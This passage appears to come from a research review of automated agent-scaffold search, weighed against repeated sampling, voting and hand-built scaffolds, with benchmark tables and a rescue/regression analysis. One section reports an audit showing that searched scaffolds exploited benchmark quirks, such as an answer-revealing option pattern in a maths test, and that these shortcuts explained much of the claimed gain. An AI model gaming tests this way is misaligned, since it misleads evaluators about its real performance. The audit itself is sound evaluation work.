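*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a search's gain comes from extra computation by letting the starting scaffold use as much per task as the searched one. On CREATE, a test that rewards a large and varied pool of good answers, the extra computation alone recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, 75% for Claude Opus 4.8 and all of it for a Qwen model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that single agents matched or beat five multi-agent designs when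 both could use the same number of reasoning tokens, except when the single agent made poor use of its context.

The comparison also depends on whether the budget is counted in programs or tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied searches for better programs, which work much like searches for scaffolds. Researchers usually let a search and its baseline try the same number of programs. But a search prompt includes earlier programs, so each proposal uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh attempt. With equal tokens, search beat fresh sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23–28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. Fresh sampling had almost stopped improving by the end of the budget while the searches were still getting better, so a larger budget might have favoured search.

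### Six automatic methods against a vote of five

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic methods for building multi-agent systems against self-consistency with five samples per question. Four of the methods do most of their search or training in advance: Hu and colleagues' search method, here called ADAS; the tree search AFlow; the supernet method MaAS; and MAS-Orchestra, which uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to delegate to sub-agents. The other two, DyLAN and MAS-Zero, assemble a team or a design for each question as it arrives. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B.

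The table shows GPT-5's results on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), very hard maths (from Humanity's Last Exam), software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) and research questions about a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus). Scores are percentages. The total cost, in brackets, includes any search the researchers ran.

| Method | Science | Hard maths | Software bugs | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
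| One answer | 87.1 ($7) | 29.9 ($34) | 43.9 ($15) | 83.3 ($13) |
| Vote of five | 87.4 ($46) | 33.9 ($116) | 57.1 ($286) | 83.9 ($67) |
| ADAS | 85.2 ($832) | 34.6 ($847) | 27.2 ($125) | 67.6 ($650) |
| AFlow | 84.1 ($275) | 32.7 ($785) | 39.1 ($998) | 75.8 ($190) |
| MaAS | 87.0 ($39) | 35.3 ($221) | 32.7 ($95) | 81.6 ($126) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 ($42) | 37.6 ($147) | 41.8 ($84) | 77.9 ($87) |
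| DyLAN | 82.3 ($38) | 35.5 ($115) | 56.0 ($227) | 76.2 ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 ($637) | 38.2 ($1,288) | 45.5 ($998) | 71.6 ($1,370) |

On the science and research questions, all six methods scored below a single plain answer. Voting barely helped there either, so extra computation of any kind did little for GPT-5. On software bugs, voting added 13 points and none of the six methods matched it. Four of them had a smaller budget than the vote on that benchmark, which put them at a disadvantage. But ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra also scored below the single answer, which cost only $15.

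According to the paper's summary, the automatic methods cost up to ten times as much as voting, but some ratios in the table are higher, such as 18 times for ADAS on the science questions.

Several choices in the experiment put the automatic methods at a disadvantage. The researchers reported each baseline's best score across the different methods' setups. To save money, they also cut the ADAS search with GPT-5 from 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 on most benchmarks. The searches had only 32 validation tasks per benchmark. On 32 tasks, the score of a design that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a search can easily select a lucky design over a better one.

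Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied this kind of selection error in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They used ADAS, another search method called ShinkaEvolve, and a simple control to design scaffolds for GPT-4.1-nano on AIME problems. The control had a model write about 50 scaffolds independently and kept the one with the best validation score. All three chosen scaffolds lost to a hand-made majority vote on the next year's problems, and the two search methods did no better than the control. When they retested the control's most promising scaffolds more carefully before choosing one, the chosen scaffold did about as well as a majority vote of ten answers. Part of the problem was therefore how the searches measured the designs they already had.

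Many of the generated designs in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues also amounted to voting over repeated samples. Half of AFlow's 14 final workflows sampled three answers to the same question and combined them. Four of these seven lost to the five-sample vote, which is unsurprising since they took fewer samples. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases, so they had little to discuss. MAS-Zero generates several answers and picks one. Fewer than 15% of its final answers came from the later rounds of its search, although users pay for those rounds in full.

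### Gains on hard maths with stronger models

The hard maths problems are the main exception, with clear gains only on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't fit a simple account in which newer models have absorbed what these scaffolds do, because the gains should then shrink as models improve. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the vote and four of the methods.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
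|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 4.8 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| AFlow | 2.8 | 9.5 | 32.7 | 19.1 |
| MaAS | 4.4 | 15.5 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| DyLAN | 3.6 | 9.3 | 35.5 | 32.1 |
| MAS-Zero | 3.2 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 29.5 |

All four methods lowered GPT-4o's score, but three raised the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model must be competent enough before a complex scaffold can help it. The voting results fit this explanation, since a vote among five answers added 0.2 points to GPT-4o's single-answer score and 4.1 to GPT-5's. GPT-4o rarely found a correct answer, so voting and teams of agents had few correct answers to use.

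Some of these gains might disappear if the budgets were equal. MAS-Zero led by 4.3 points with GPT-5 but cost 11 times as much as the vote, and nobody tested a vote over 50 answers. MAS-Orchestra is stronger evidence for search, because it led by 3.7 points and cost only 27% more. However, the researchers used an orchestrator that its developers had already trained, so that figure excludes the cost of training it.

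MaAS provides the most favourable comparison. With Gemini, it beat the vote by 8.3 points, or 14 more correct answers out of 168, at nearly the same cost ($249 against $244). This result comes from a single run. On this benchmark, MaAS could also use a "Programmer" component that the vote didn't have. If that component let the model run calculations as code, some of the gain may come from the tool, and a plain model with the same tool might have done just as well.

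### A task where an expert's design won easily

To find out whether the benchmarks were the cause, Jwalapuram and colleagues made a task that should suit a team of agents. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The question is which investor could have reached a given profit first, or last. Solving it means finding each investor's trades, calculating their profits so far, working out the price they still need, and checking when that price was available. The work for each investor is independent, so agents can do it in parallel.

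The researchers also designed a scaffold for the task by hand:

1. One model call turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and rules.
2. For each investor, a second agent extracts the relevant prices and dates.
3. A third agent receives only those extracts and does the calculations.
4. Ordinary Python code passes the work between the agents, compares the results and picks the winner.

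With GPT-5, this design solved 96.5% of the 588 problems, compared with 57.0% for the vote of five, and cost 16% more. The automatic methods all scored far lower. MAS-Orchestra beat the vote by 6.0 points and DyLAN by 4.3, while AFlow tied with it. ADAS scored 20.2%, less than half of GPT-5's single-answer score. MAS-Zero scored 33.8% and cost over $9,000.

The search methods therefore failed to find a scaffold that helped GPT-5 enormously, so their results don't show that GPT-5 no longer benefits from scaffolds. The expert's design also helped stronger models more. It raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1% but left GPT-4o at about 22%, because GPT-4o kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

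The comparison favored the expert, though, because the same researchers wrote the task and the scaffold and knew exactly which steps a solution needed. The searches had to find those steps using 16 validation problems, and ADAS had only ten rounds with GPT-5. The result shows how much a good design can help on a task with a known structure, but most real tasks don't come with a description of their structure.

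### Five attempts at command-line tasks

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used newer ones and controlled the budget more tightly. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method started from the same simple scaffold, with a command line as its only tool, and could make five attempts at each task. They compared four ways of using those attempts:

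- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts and keeps one.
- **Sequential refinement** shows the model a summary of its last attempt before the next one.
- **Scaffold evolution** attempts every task once per round, then has the model revise one scaffold shared by all the tasks. The researchers used the AHE search method for this.
- **Per-task rewriting** revises the scaffold separately for each task between attempts.

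In the first experiment, the agents had no access to the tests that determine whether a solution is correct. After parallel sampling, the model itself had to pick the best of its five attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
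| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Scaffold evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Per-task rewriting | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Parallel sampling helped all three models. Scaffold evolution ended slightly below the starting scaffold on average, mainly because GPT-5.4's score fell by almost six points. The budget excludes scaffold editing, and counting it would make evolution look slightly worse.

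In the second experiment, the agents received the test results, and the tests also determined the final answer. Wang and colleagues report an average of 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for the evolved scaffold, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts a success if any of five attempts passes, while the second is the success rate of single attempts. The evolved scaffold scores 79.0% by the any-of-five measure.

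Nearly all of the remaining gap between evolution and parallel sampling comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini. Under the any-of-five rule, evolution scored 64.6% with that model and parallel sampling scored 74.1%. The scores were closer with Opus 4.6 (83.2% for evolution and 84.8% for parallel sampling) and GPT-5.4 (89.3% and 87.1%), so for these two models, changing the scaffold between attempts was about as good as leaving it alone. Sequential refinement had the highest average, 87.1%, so the best use of test results was to show them to the model and let it try again.

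The researchers also read the edits to see why they helped so little. Many stored the solution to one task, such as which version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in a particular dataset. A capable agent can often rediscover such facts in one attempt, so storing them in the scaffold saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success. The hardest tasks, which require deep subject knowledge, stayed unsolved.

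The result was similar with a larger budget. With ten attempts per task and no tests, Opus 4.6 solved 73.6% of tasks with parallel sampling and 71.9% with scaffold evolution.

### A reversal on long games

Terminal-Bench may be a poor benchmark for finding gains from scaffolds, since a good model with a command line can already complete most of its tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two sets of long games. They compared per-task rewriting with sequential refinement, starting from strong existing scaffolds, and left out the search for one shared scaffold.

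In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it. The agents started with VISTA, a scaffold built for these games, with its memory switched off. When they could rewrite their memory, skills, tools and other parts of the scaffold during play, Claude Opus 4.8's average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both are gains of about 80%. Letting the agents rewrite only their memory raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9, so more than half of each gain depended on also rewriting the skills, tools and other parts.

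Most of the useful tools let the model see or search more accurately. In one game, the player has to match small symbols that may be rotated or mirrored. With memory alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, tried combinations for over a thousand moves, and never got past the second of six levels. When it could change the full scaffold, it wrote a short program that compares symbols in every orientation and finished the game in 256 moves. In another game, Opus 4.8 wrote a search program that solved the last level in 20 moves, compared with 133 with memory alone.

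The 80% figure reflects the number of moves the agent took as well as the levels it completed. Each level's score depends on the square of the ratio of human moves to the agent's moves, so an agent that takes twice as many moves as a person gets a quarter of the credit. The number of levels completed rose by less than 40% with each model. Each method could make up to 2,000 moves per game, but thinking and running tools the agent had made did not count as moves. Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 130 times per game, so the methods had equal move budgets but may not have used equal computation.

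The test on EdgeBench games avoids this problem by giving both methods 12 hours, including the time spent editing the scaffold. The agent writes a program that plays a game, such as running a theme park or exploring a dungeon, and improves it using the scores. Per-task rewriting raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall. Scores rose in four of the five games with Opus and in three with GPT-5.4, based on two runs of each.

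Wang and colleagues think rewriting helps when a task is hard, unfamiliar and rich in feedback. This seems plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of any of these conditions. They also don't show that a search can find a reusable design for games, because each agent adapted its scaffold to the game it was playing. Even a large gain from rewriting can be short-lived. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.0, and a scaffold in which only the memory changes, so further rewriting can't improve that combination's scores on these games.

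### Paying for a search once

Defenders of agent design search object that these comparisons count its cost unfairly. A user pays for a search once and can reuse the result on any number of tasks, but pays for five samples on every task. *VideoEvolve* (2026), for instance, made 217,767 model calls to find a scaffold for locating events in videos, and using the scaffold doesn't require repeating them. A search can also be fairly cheap. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a full search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, cost $117.

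This objection weakens the cost figures of Jwalapuram and colleagues, who spread the price of each search over a few hundred questions at most. Once the search was over, AFlow's three-answer workflows would presumably cost less per question than a vote among five answers. But the objection doesn't affect the accuracy figures, and a design that scores lower than voting isn't worth reusing even if the search is already paid for.

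Reuse also saves money only if the scaffold is cheap to run. The full scaffold in *VideoEvolve* made more calls per question than the simple one it started from. But in *Evo²* (2026), the scaffold found by search for a set of programming tasks improved results and made 36 calls per task, down from 43. Some searches also find nothing to reuse. In *HarnessX* (2026), one search with GPT-5.4 used 143.7 million tokens on GAIA without improving on its starting scaffold.

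The other part of the objection is that repeated attempts need a way to recognise a correct answer. In the Terminal-Bench experiments, parallel sampling gained 14.4 points when the answer was chosen using tests, but only 4.1 when the model had to choose. Most users' tasks don't come with tests, but a search needs them only for its practice tasks. It could use the feedback from those tests to build a better scaffold for tasks that have none.

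Wang and colleagues tested this argument on held-out tasks, which is the right way to test it. They evolved a scaffold on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks with access to the tests, used 10 more to select the best version, and measured it on the remaining 34. It gained 1.2 points with Opus 4.6, nothing with GPT-5.4, and lost 1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini, for an average change of about zero. With 34 tasks and two runs, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Still, the search had every advantage its defenders ask for, and it produced no measurable average improvement that users could carry over to new tasks.

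Held-out scores can also overstate the value of a search. Ding and colleagues audited the scaffolds from 21 searches that had clearly improved their scores on the search tasks. They disabled any shortcut that exploited a quirk of the benchmark and measured how far the score fell. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for another 14%.

One of their benchmarks was a multiple-choice maths test. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. All three search methods they tested found the pattern. The held-out questions had the same flaw, so the shortcut worked there too. One scaffold for a very small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option and 22 of the 71 that did not.

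This audit covered mostly small models but included three searches with Claude Opus 4.8. On the maths test, the shortcut accounted for the whole gain of 48.6 points. On CREATE, extra computation accounted for three-quarters of the gain, and on SWE-bench Verified the search produced no gain. Searches for smaller models did better on that benchmark, and most of their gain held up in the audit, but two of the resulting scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on held-out bugs.

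The best evidence for the defenders of design search comes from searches that guard against overfitting. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) limited how many changes the designer could make at once and tightened the limit as the search went on. A critic rejected edits that mentioned particular tasks or answers, and an edit that made the scaffold more expensive had to raise the score enough to justify the expense. With Claude Opus 4.8, the resulting scaffolds beat the starting ones by roughly two to five points in all six held-out tests. Five of the six used benchmarks that were not part of the search, so the gains are less likely to come from quirks shared by the search and test tasks.

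In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), each model improved its own 49-line scaffold using tasks from five benchmarks at once. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0 points and GLM-5.3 gained 5.3. On five other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points, mostly because its new scaffold shortened long outputs. Long outputs had crashed the original scaffold on 65 BrowseComp-Plus tasks, and the new scaffold solved 57 of them.

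Repeated sampling is unlikely to fix that kind of failure, because a second attempt in the same scaffold will probably crash for the same reason. But a search may not be necessary either. With the same model, the ready-made Codex agent scored 93% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 90% for the searched scaffold, and the two averaged nearly the same across the five benchmarks.

Neither Xia and colleagues nor Xu compared their scaffolds with repeated sampling, so the comparison the defenders want is still missing. A rough comparison across studies is possible. Without tests, five attempts raised Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench by 4.8 points, about as much as the better held-out gains in *RRSI*. If gains of that size hold up, a searched scaffold would be better value for someone with many similar tasks, provided it costs well under five times as much to run as the simple one.

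## Can search still improve an agent that already succeeds most of the time?

A scaffold change that helps a mediocre agent can hurt a good one, because a good agent has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. *TransHarness* gives a formula for how selective a change must be to help a strong agent. Searches have raised strong agents' scores by a few points, but most of these gains are individually too small to distinguish from chance.

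### Rescues and regressions

Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks before and after an edit to its scaffold. Three numbers determine the result:

- p0 is the share of tasks that the agent solved before the edit.
- r, the rescue rate, is the share of its former failures that it now solves.
- q, the regression rate, is the share of its former successes that it now fails.

After the edit, the agent still solves a share p0(1 − q) of the tasks and newly solves a share (1 − p0)r. Subtracting p0 from their sum gives the net gain, (1 − p0)r − p0q. This gain cannot exceed 1 − p0, the share of tasks the agent used to fail, and it is positive only if q is below r(1 − p0)/p0.

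The table applies this to an edit that rescues 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. The middle row uses the starting score of the main agent in *TransHarness*.

| Success before the edit | Points from rescues | Points lost to regressions | Net gain | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 5.0 | +10.0 | 30% |
| 73.2% | 8.0 | 7.3 | +0.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 9.0 | −6.0 | 3.3% |

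This edit stops helping once the agent solves 75% of tasks without it. In general, the threshold is r/(r + q), where r is the rescue rate and q is the regression rate. To help an agent that already solves 90% of tasks, an edit needs a rescue rate more than nine times its regression rate. At 95%, the rescue rate must be more than nineteen times the regression rate.

A frozen design that once helped can therefore start to hurt performance as the model improves. For example, a design might tell the agent to recheck its whole solution before submitting. If the agent usually submits broken code, most runs need the recheck. With a better model, most runs are already correct, and rechecking may lead the agent to abandon a correct answer or run out of time.

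However, r and q also change with the model, so the formula can't predict when this will happen. A stronger model may ignore bad advice, which lowers q, or make better use of good advice, which raises r. But its remaining failures may be ones that no advice can fix.

Chance also affects the measured values of r and q. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving every task and is run twice without any edit, the second run will "rescue" 90% of the first run's failures and "break" 10% of its successes. The two effects cancel exactly. The net gain depends only on the two success rates, but r and q also depend on which runs the researchers pair.

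A scaffold can keep regressions low by intervening only in runs that are clearly going wrong. *TransHarness* describes the gain from a single intervention as the share of runs in which it acts, multiplied by its average effect on success in those runs. Shortening an output that would otherwise crash the agent can do little damage, because the run would have failed anyway. Xu found that almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from a searched scaffold came from runs that had previously ended in an error or a timeout, and its share of wrong answers did not fall. For GLM-5.3, though, more than half of the gain came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer, so search can do more than prevent crashes.

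### Learning when to step in

The search method in *TransHarness* tries to raise r without raising q. It learns from tasks that the same agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails:

1. The agent attempts each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro three times in its existing scaffold.
2. For a task with both outcomes, a designer compares a successful run with a failed one and writes a policy. The policy has a trigger, which determines when to step in, and guidance on what the agent should check at that point.
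3. A reviewer rewords the guidance or sends the policy back for one revision.
4. A program replays the trigger on recorded runs of other tasks. It rejects triggers that fire almost everywhere, and those that single out successful runs more often than failed ones.
5. Another reviewer rejects any policy that relies on the original task's solution, lacks support in the recorded runs, or orders a correction without a failed check or a stated requirement to justify it.
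6. The researchers freeze the remaining policies before testing them on other benchmarks.

In one case, the designer first wrote guidance that told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer noticed a run in which the agent had reasonably left an unrelated failure alone. The revised guidance tells the agent to fix only failures caused by its own change and to report the rest. For one agent, 26 pairs of runs produced 11 policies that passed the replay, and 8 of those also passed the final review.

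The main test was DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from code repositories that the search had not used. The researchers compared four search methods that started from the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the executor. The rates in the last two columns follow from the reported gains and losses.

| Search method | Score (%) | Points from rescues | Points lost | r | q |
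|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 73.2 | | | | |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 47% | 23% |
| Self-Harness | 73.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 49% | 18% |
| RRSI | 73.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 43% | 15% |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 48% | 13% |

All four methods fixed a similar share of the tasks the agent had failed, and their ranking depended mostly on how many tasks it had solved before but now failed. The Meta-Harness scaffold gained 2.0 points on the tasks used in its search but lost 4.1 points on DeepSWE.

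The comparison puts Meta-Harness and RRSI at a disadvantage. The reproduction of Meta-Harness tested only one candidate scaffold, whereas a typical run by Lee and colleagues tried about 60. None of the RRSI candidates passed that method's own acceptance rule, so the researchers tested the best of the rejected ones. In normal use, RRSI would have kept the starting scaffold. Self-Harness, by contrast, used 1,000 new runs and about 32 times as many tokens as TransHarness, but succeeded on only one more of 339 runs than the starting scaffold.

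The researchers also changed parts of their own method to see what mattered:

- Giving the same guidance at the first opportunity, instead of waiting for the trigger, lowered the score from 76.4% to 72.6%. Rescues hardly changed, but regressions rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points.
- Telling the agent what correction to make, instead of what to check, lowered the score to 65.5%.
- Learning from 50 tasks instead of 100 rescued more failures but lost 17.1 points to regressions, which left the agent below its starting score. The procedure for the smaller sets also differed in some details, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause.

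These results fit the formula well. When an agent already solves nearly three-quarters of its tasks, even sound advice hurts its performance if given at the wrong moment.

### Gains on mature scaffolds

The researchers repeated the procedure with three models, running each in a simple loop and in its developer's coding product. The table shows scores before and after, in per cent.

| Model | DeepSWE, simple loop | DeepSWE, company's scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.1, simple loop | Terminal-Bench 2.1, company's scaffold |
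|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 → 69.0 | 55.8 → 63.7 | 85.4 → 86.5 | 86.5 → 89.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 → 67.3 | 60.2 → 61.9 | 77.5 → 82.0 | 82.0 → 83.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 → 76.4 | 70.8 → 75.2 | 84.3 → 86.5 | 89.9 → 95.5 |

The strongest agent had the largest relative gain. DeepSeek's own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, already solved 89.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks. The learned policies added 5.6 percentage points, removing over half of its failures.

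That gain amounts to about five tasks out of 89, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 12.4 points. The interval for DeepSeek in the simple loop on DeepSWE, from −2.4 to 8.8, also includes zero. The gain there was 6.2 points in one run of the benchmark, 3.5 in another and zero in the last. The better evidence is that all twelve scores rose, which would be unlikely if the method did nothing, even allowing for the tasks that many of the comparisons share.

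Mature scaffolds aren't always hard to improve. On DeepSWE, all three companies' products scored lower than the simple loop running the same model. Learned policies raised the score of Qwen's product by 7.9 points, but it was still below that of the simple loop without policies. A Qwen user would have gained more by switching to the simple loop than by running this search. On Terminal-Bench, where the companies' products beat the simple loop, learned policies added 3.4, 1.1 and 5.6 points.

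The researchers ran a separate search for each combination of model and scaffold, so these gains don't show that one design keeps its value from model to model. The closest evidence of transfer is that the policies for DeepSeek Harness came from runs of the September release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and still seemed to help the October release. The researchers also did not test whether repeated attempts would have helped as much.

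### One changed instruction

Improvements made by hand can also show whether a strong agent has room to improve. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov ran OpenAI's Codex agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 and changed a single instruction. The baseline instruction was "Continue working until you have completed your task." In the new version, the agent was told to continue while it was confident, and to stop and report if it met a problem or was unsure how to proceed.

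A script replied to the reports, which no person read. The reply included a reminder of the goal, suggested rereading the description of the environment if needed, and repeated the instruction. The baseline agent could also receive this reminder, but only if it stopped early despite being told to carry on.

Rodionov also tested two versions made for these games. One was the stop-and-report agent with an added rule that a script restarted the level when the game was over, and the agent was no longer supposed to. The other was a specialised agent from earlier work. It also sorted observations by level and attempt, and it required the model to keep a written account of how the game works. Neither version received extra game rules or solutions. The description given to every agent already explained when to restart.

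The table gives average scores out of 100. The figures in brackets are the tokens used to play all 25 games, in millions, weighted roughly by price.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restart | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
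| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

The new instruction helped in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The scripted restart then recovered 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent, with the smallest share in the strongest setting. The benefit from such a simple rule is surprising, since the agent already knew the rule and had the means to follow it.

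The specialised agent's lead over the baseline fell from about 26 points in the weakest setting to 8 in the strongest, but it rose from 35% to 79% as a share of the points the baseline missed. The lead in points shrank because the baseline missed far fewer points in the strongest setting.

The specialised agent also used more weighted tokens than the baseline, nearly seven times as many in the weakest setting and about 1.7 times as many in the strongest. Some of this increase may result from its success, because an agent that reaches more levels plays for longer. Rodionov did not match the budgets, so extra computation could explain part of the specialised agent's gains.

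Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from extra high to maximum improved the baseline almost as much as adding the specialised scaffold did. The change in effort took the baseline's score from 70.8 to 89.6 and slightly lowered its cost. The specialised agent scored 92.2 at extra high effort, but cost about three-quarters more than the baseline at maximum effort. The scaffold still added 8 points at maximum effort, but it added 21 at extra high effort, so testing only at the lower setting would have overstated its benefit at the higher one.

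Rodionov tested the stop-and-report instruction in other environments to check that it was not specific to these games. On AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths not used to choose the instruction, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The loss came with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, which had the highest baseline score there (86.9%), but it is small enough that it may well be noise.

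A stronger model doesn't always benefit less from what a scaffold provides. In the maze experiments, having the agent play seven tutorial mazes first lowered GPT-5.5's score on the next maze by 2 to 9 points. The same tutorials raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by a little over 2 points at extra high effort. At maximum effort, they helped one version of the agent and hurt the other.

Rodionov wrote all of these changes by hand. The study shows that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol could still be improved, but not that a search would have found the improvements.

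### Whether harder tasks restore the headroom

Defenders of agent design search can reply that the ceiling of 1 − p0 applies to a particular benchmark, not to agents in general. Once models solve most of the tasks in one benchmark, people give them harder work, and the success rate falls again. The defenders are clearly right about the ceiling. In a 49-line scaffold, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 56% of tasks on the five benchmarks that Xu chose partly for their difficulty.

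But a low success rate doesn't ensure that a scaffold can fix the failures. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, ran the same search procedure for three models on software bugs in eight programming languages. In most of the 24 combinations of model and language, the searched scaffold beat a minimal one on held-out bugs, and in 14 it matched or beat mini-SWE-agent. The exceptions were Python, which showed no gain with any model, and GPT-5-mini, which gained little in any language.

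GPT-5-mini was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent, so it had plenty of failures to fix. But the successful searches mostly corrected procedural mistakes that a rule can prevent, such as submitting code that doesn't compile, editing a test file in a way that clashes with the hidden tests, or never running the relevant test. GPT-5-mini made few of these mistakes. It mostly failed because it looked in the wrong part of the code or wrote an incorrect fix. In Python, all three models already avoided most of the procedural mistakes.

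Yang and colleagues noticed these exceptions only after seeing the results, and they ran only one search per combination, with 50 test bugs each. Their explanation is plausible but needs a new test. If it is right, examining an agent's failures before a search would be a cheap way to judge whether searching is likely to help.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* provides evidence that search mostly improves performance on tasks that an agent can already solve some of the time. On LawBench, search raised a small model's average success rate by about 25 points, and 21 of those came from tasks that the original agent had solved at least once in 64 attempts. On a chemistry benchmark with a lot of room for improvement, search helped little, and 68 of 100 tasks remained unsolved in all 64 attempts even with the searched scaffold.

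The same study divided two other benchmarks, HotpotQA and AppWorld, by difficulty. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. On the easy ones, an 8-billion-parameter model in a searched scaffold matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in the original scaffold. It never did so on the hard ones, and none of the 40 scaffolds from one search did either. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, no searched scaffold beat raising the model's reasoning effort.

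However, a scaffold can sometimes turn an impossible task into an easy one. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold looked up articles twice, but its second query only restated the question, so the model never saw the article it needed in 128 attempts. The scaffold produced by search used the name from the first lookup as its second query, and the model answered correctly 122 times. The model had failed because it lacked information, which a scaffold can supply. These experiments used fairly small models, and a current frontier model would probably have written a better query without help.

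Xu gives a more recent example of new tasks giving search room to improve an agent again. After searching on five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol continued revising its scaffold on Claw-Eval, which includes tasks with images and video. At first, the agent spent so long looking at images that it missed the deadline on 22 of the 34 held-out visual tasks. The revised scaffold limited how many images it could view and reminded it to answer in time. Its score on those tasks rose by 10.4 points.

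The same revision also lowered the average score on the five original benchmarks by 2.7 points. On one of them, GAIA2, the agent's score fell from 47% to 38% because a new rule made one type of task impossible to complete. The search had rerun some old tasks to guard against regressions, but none was of that type. New tasks can introduce failures that are easy to fix, but a user who keeps one scaffold for all tasks also risks breaking more tasks that the agent already completes.

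### Searched scaffolds against mature ones

The apparent room for improvement also depends on the baseline. A search that starts from a crude scaffold can report a large gain without beating the scaffolds already available. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check this because it also tested five ready-made scaffolds on the same held-out tasks with the same executors.

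Their searches started from small, deliberately untuned scaffolds and, for GAIA, from a stub that did not work. They report each gain as the share of failures removed, which can be converted back into a score. The table shows results for ten combinations of a designer model and the coding tool it worked in, each averaged over two searches.

| Tasks | Start (%) | Median search (%) | Best search (%) | Best ready-made scaffold (%) |
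|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 34 | 67 | 76 | 73 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 46 | 53 | 72 | 70 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 24 | 34 | 46 | 61 (OpenCode) |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0 | 31 | 49 | 51 (OpenHands) |

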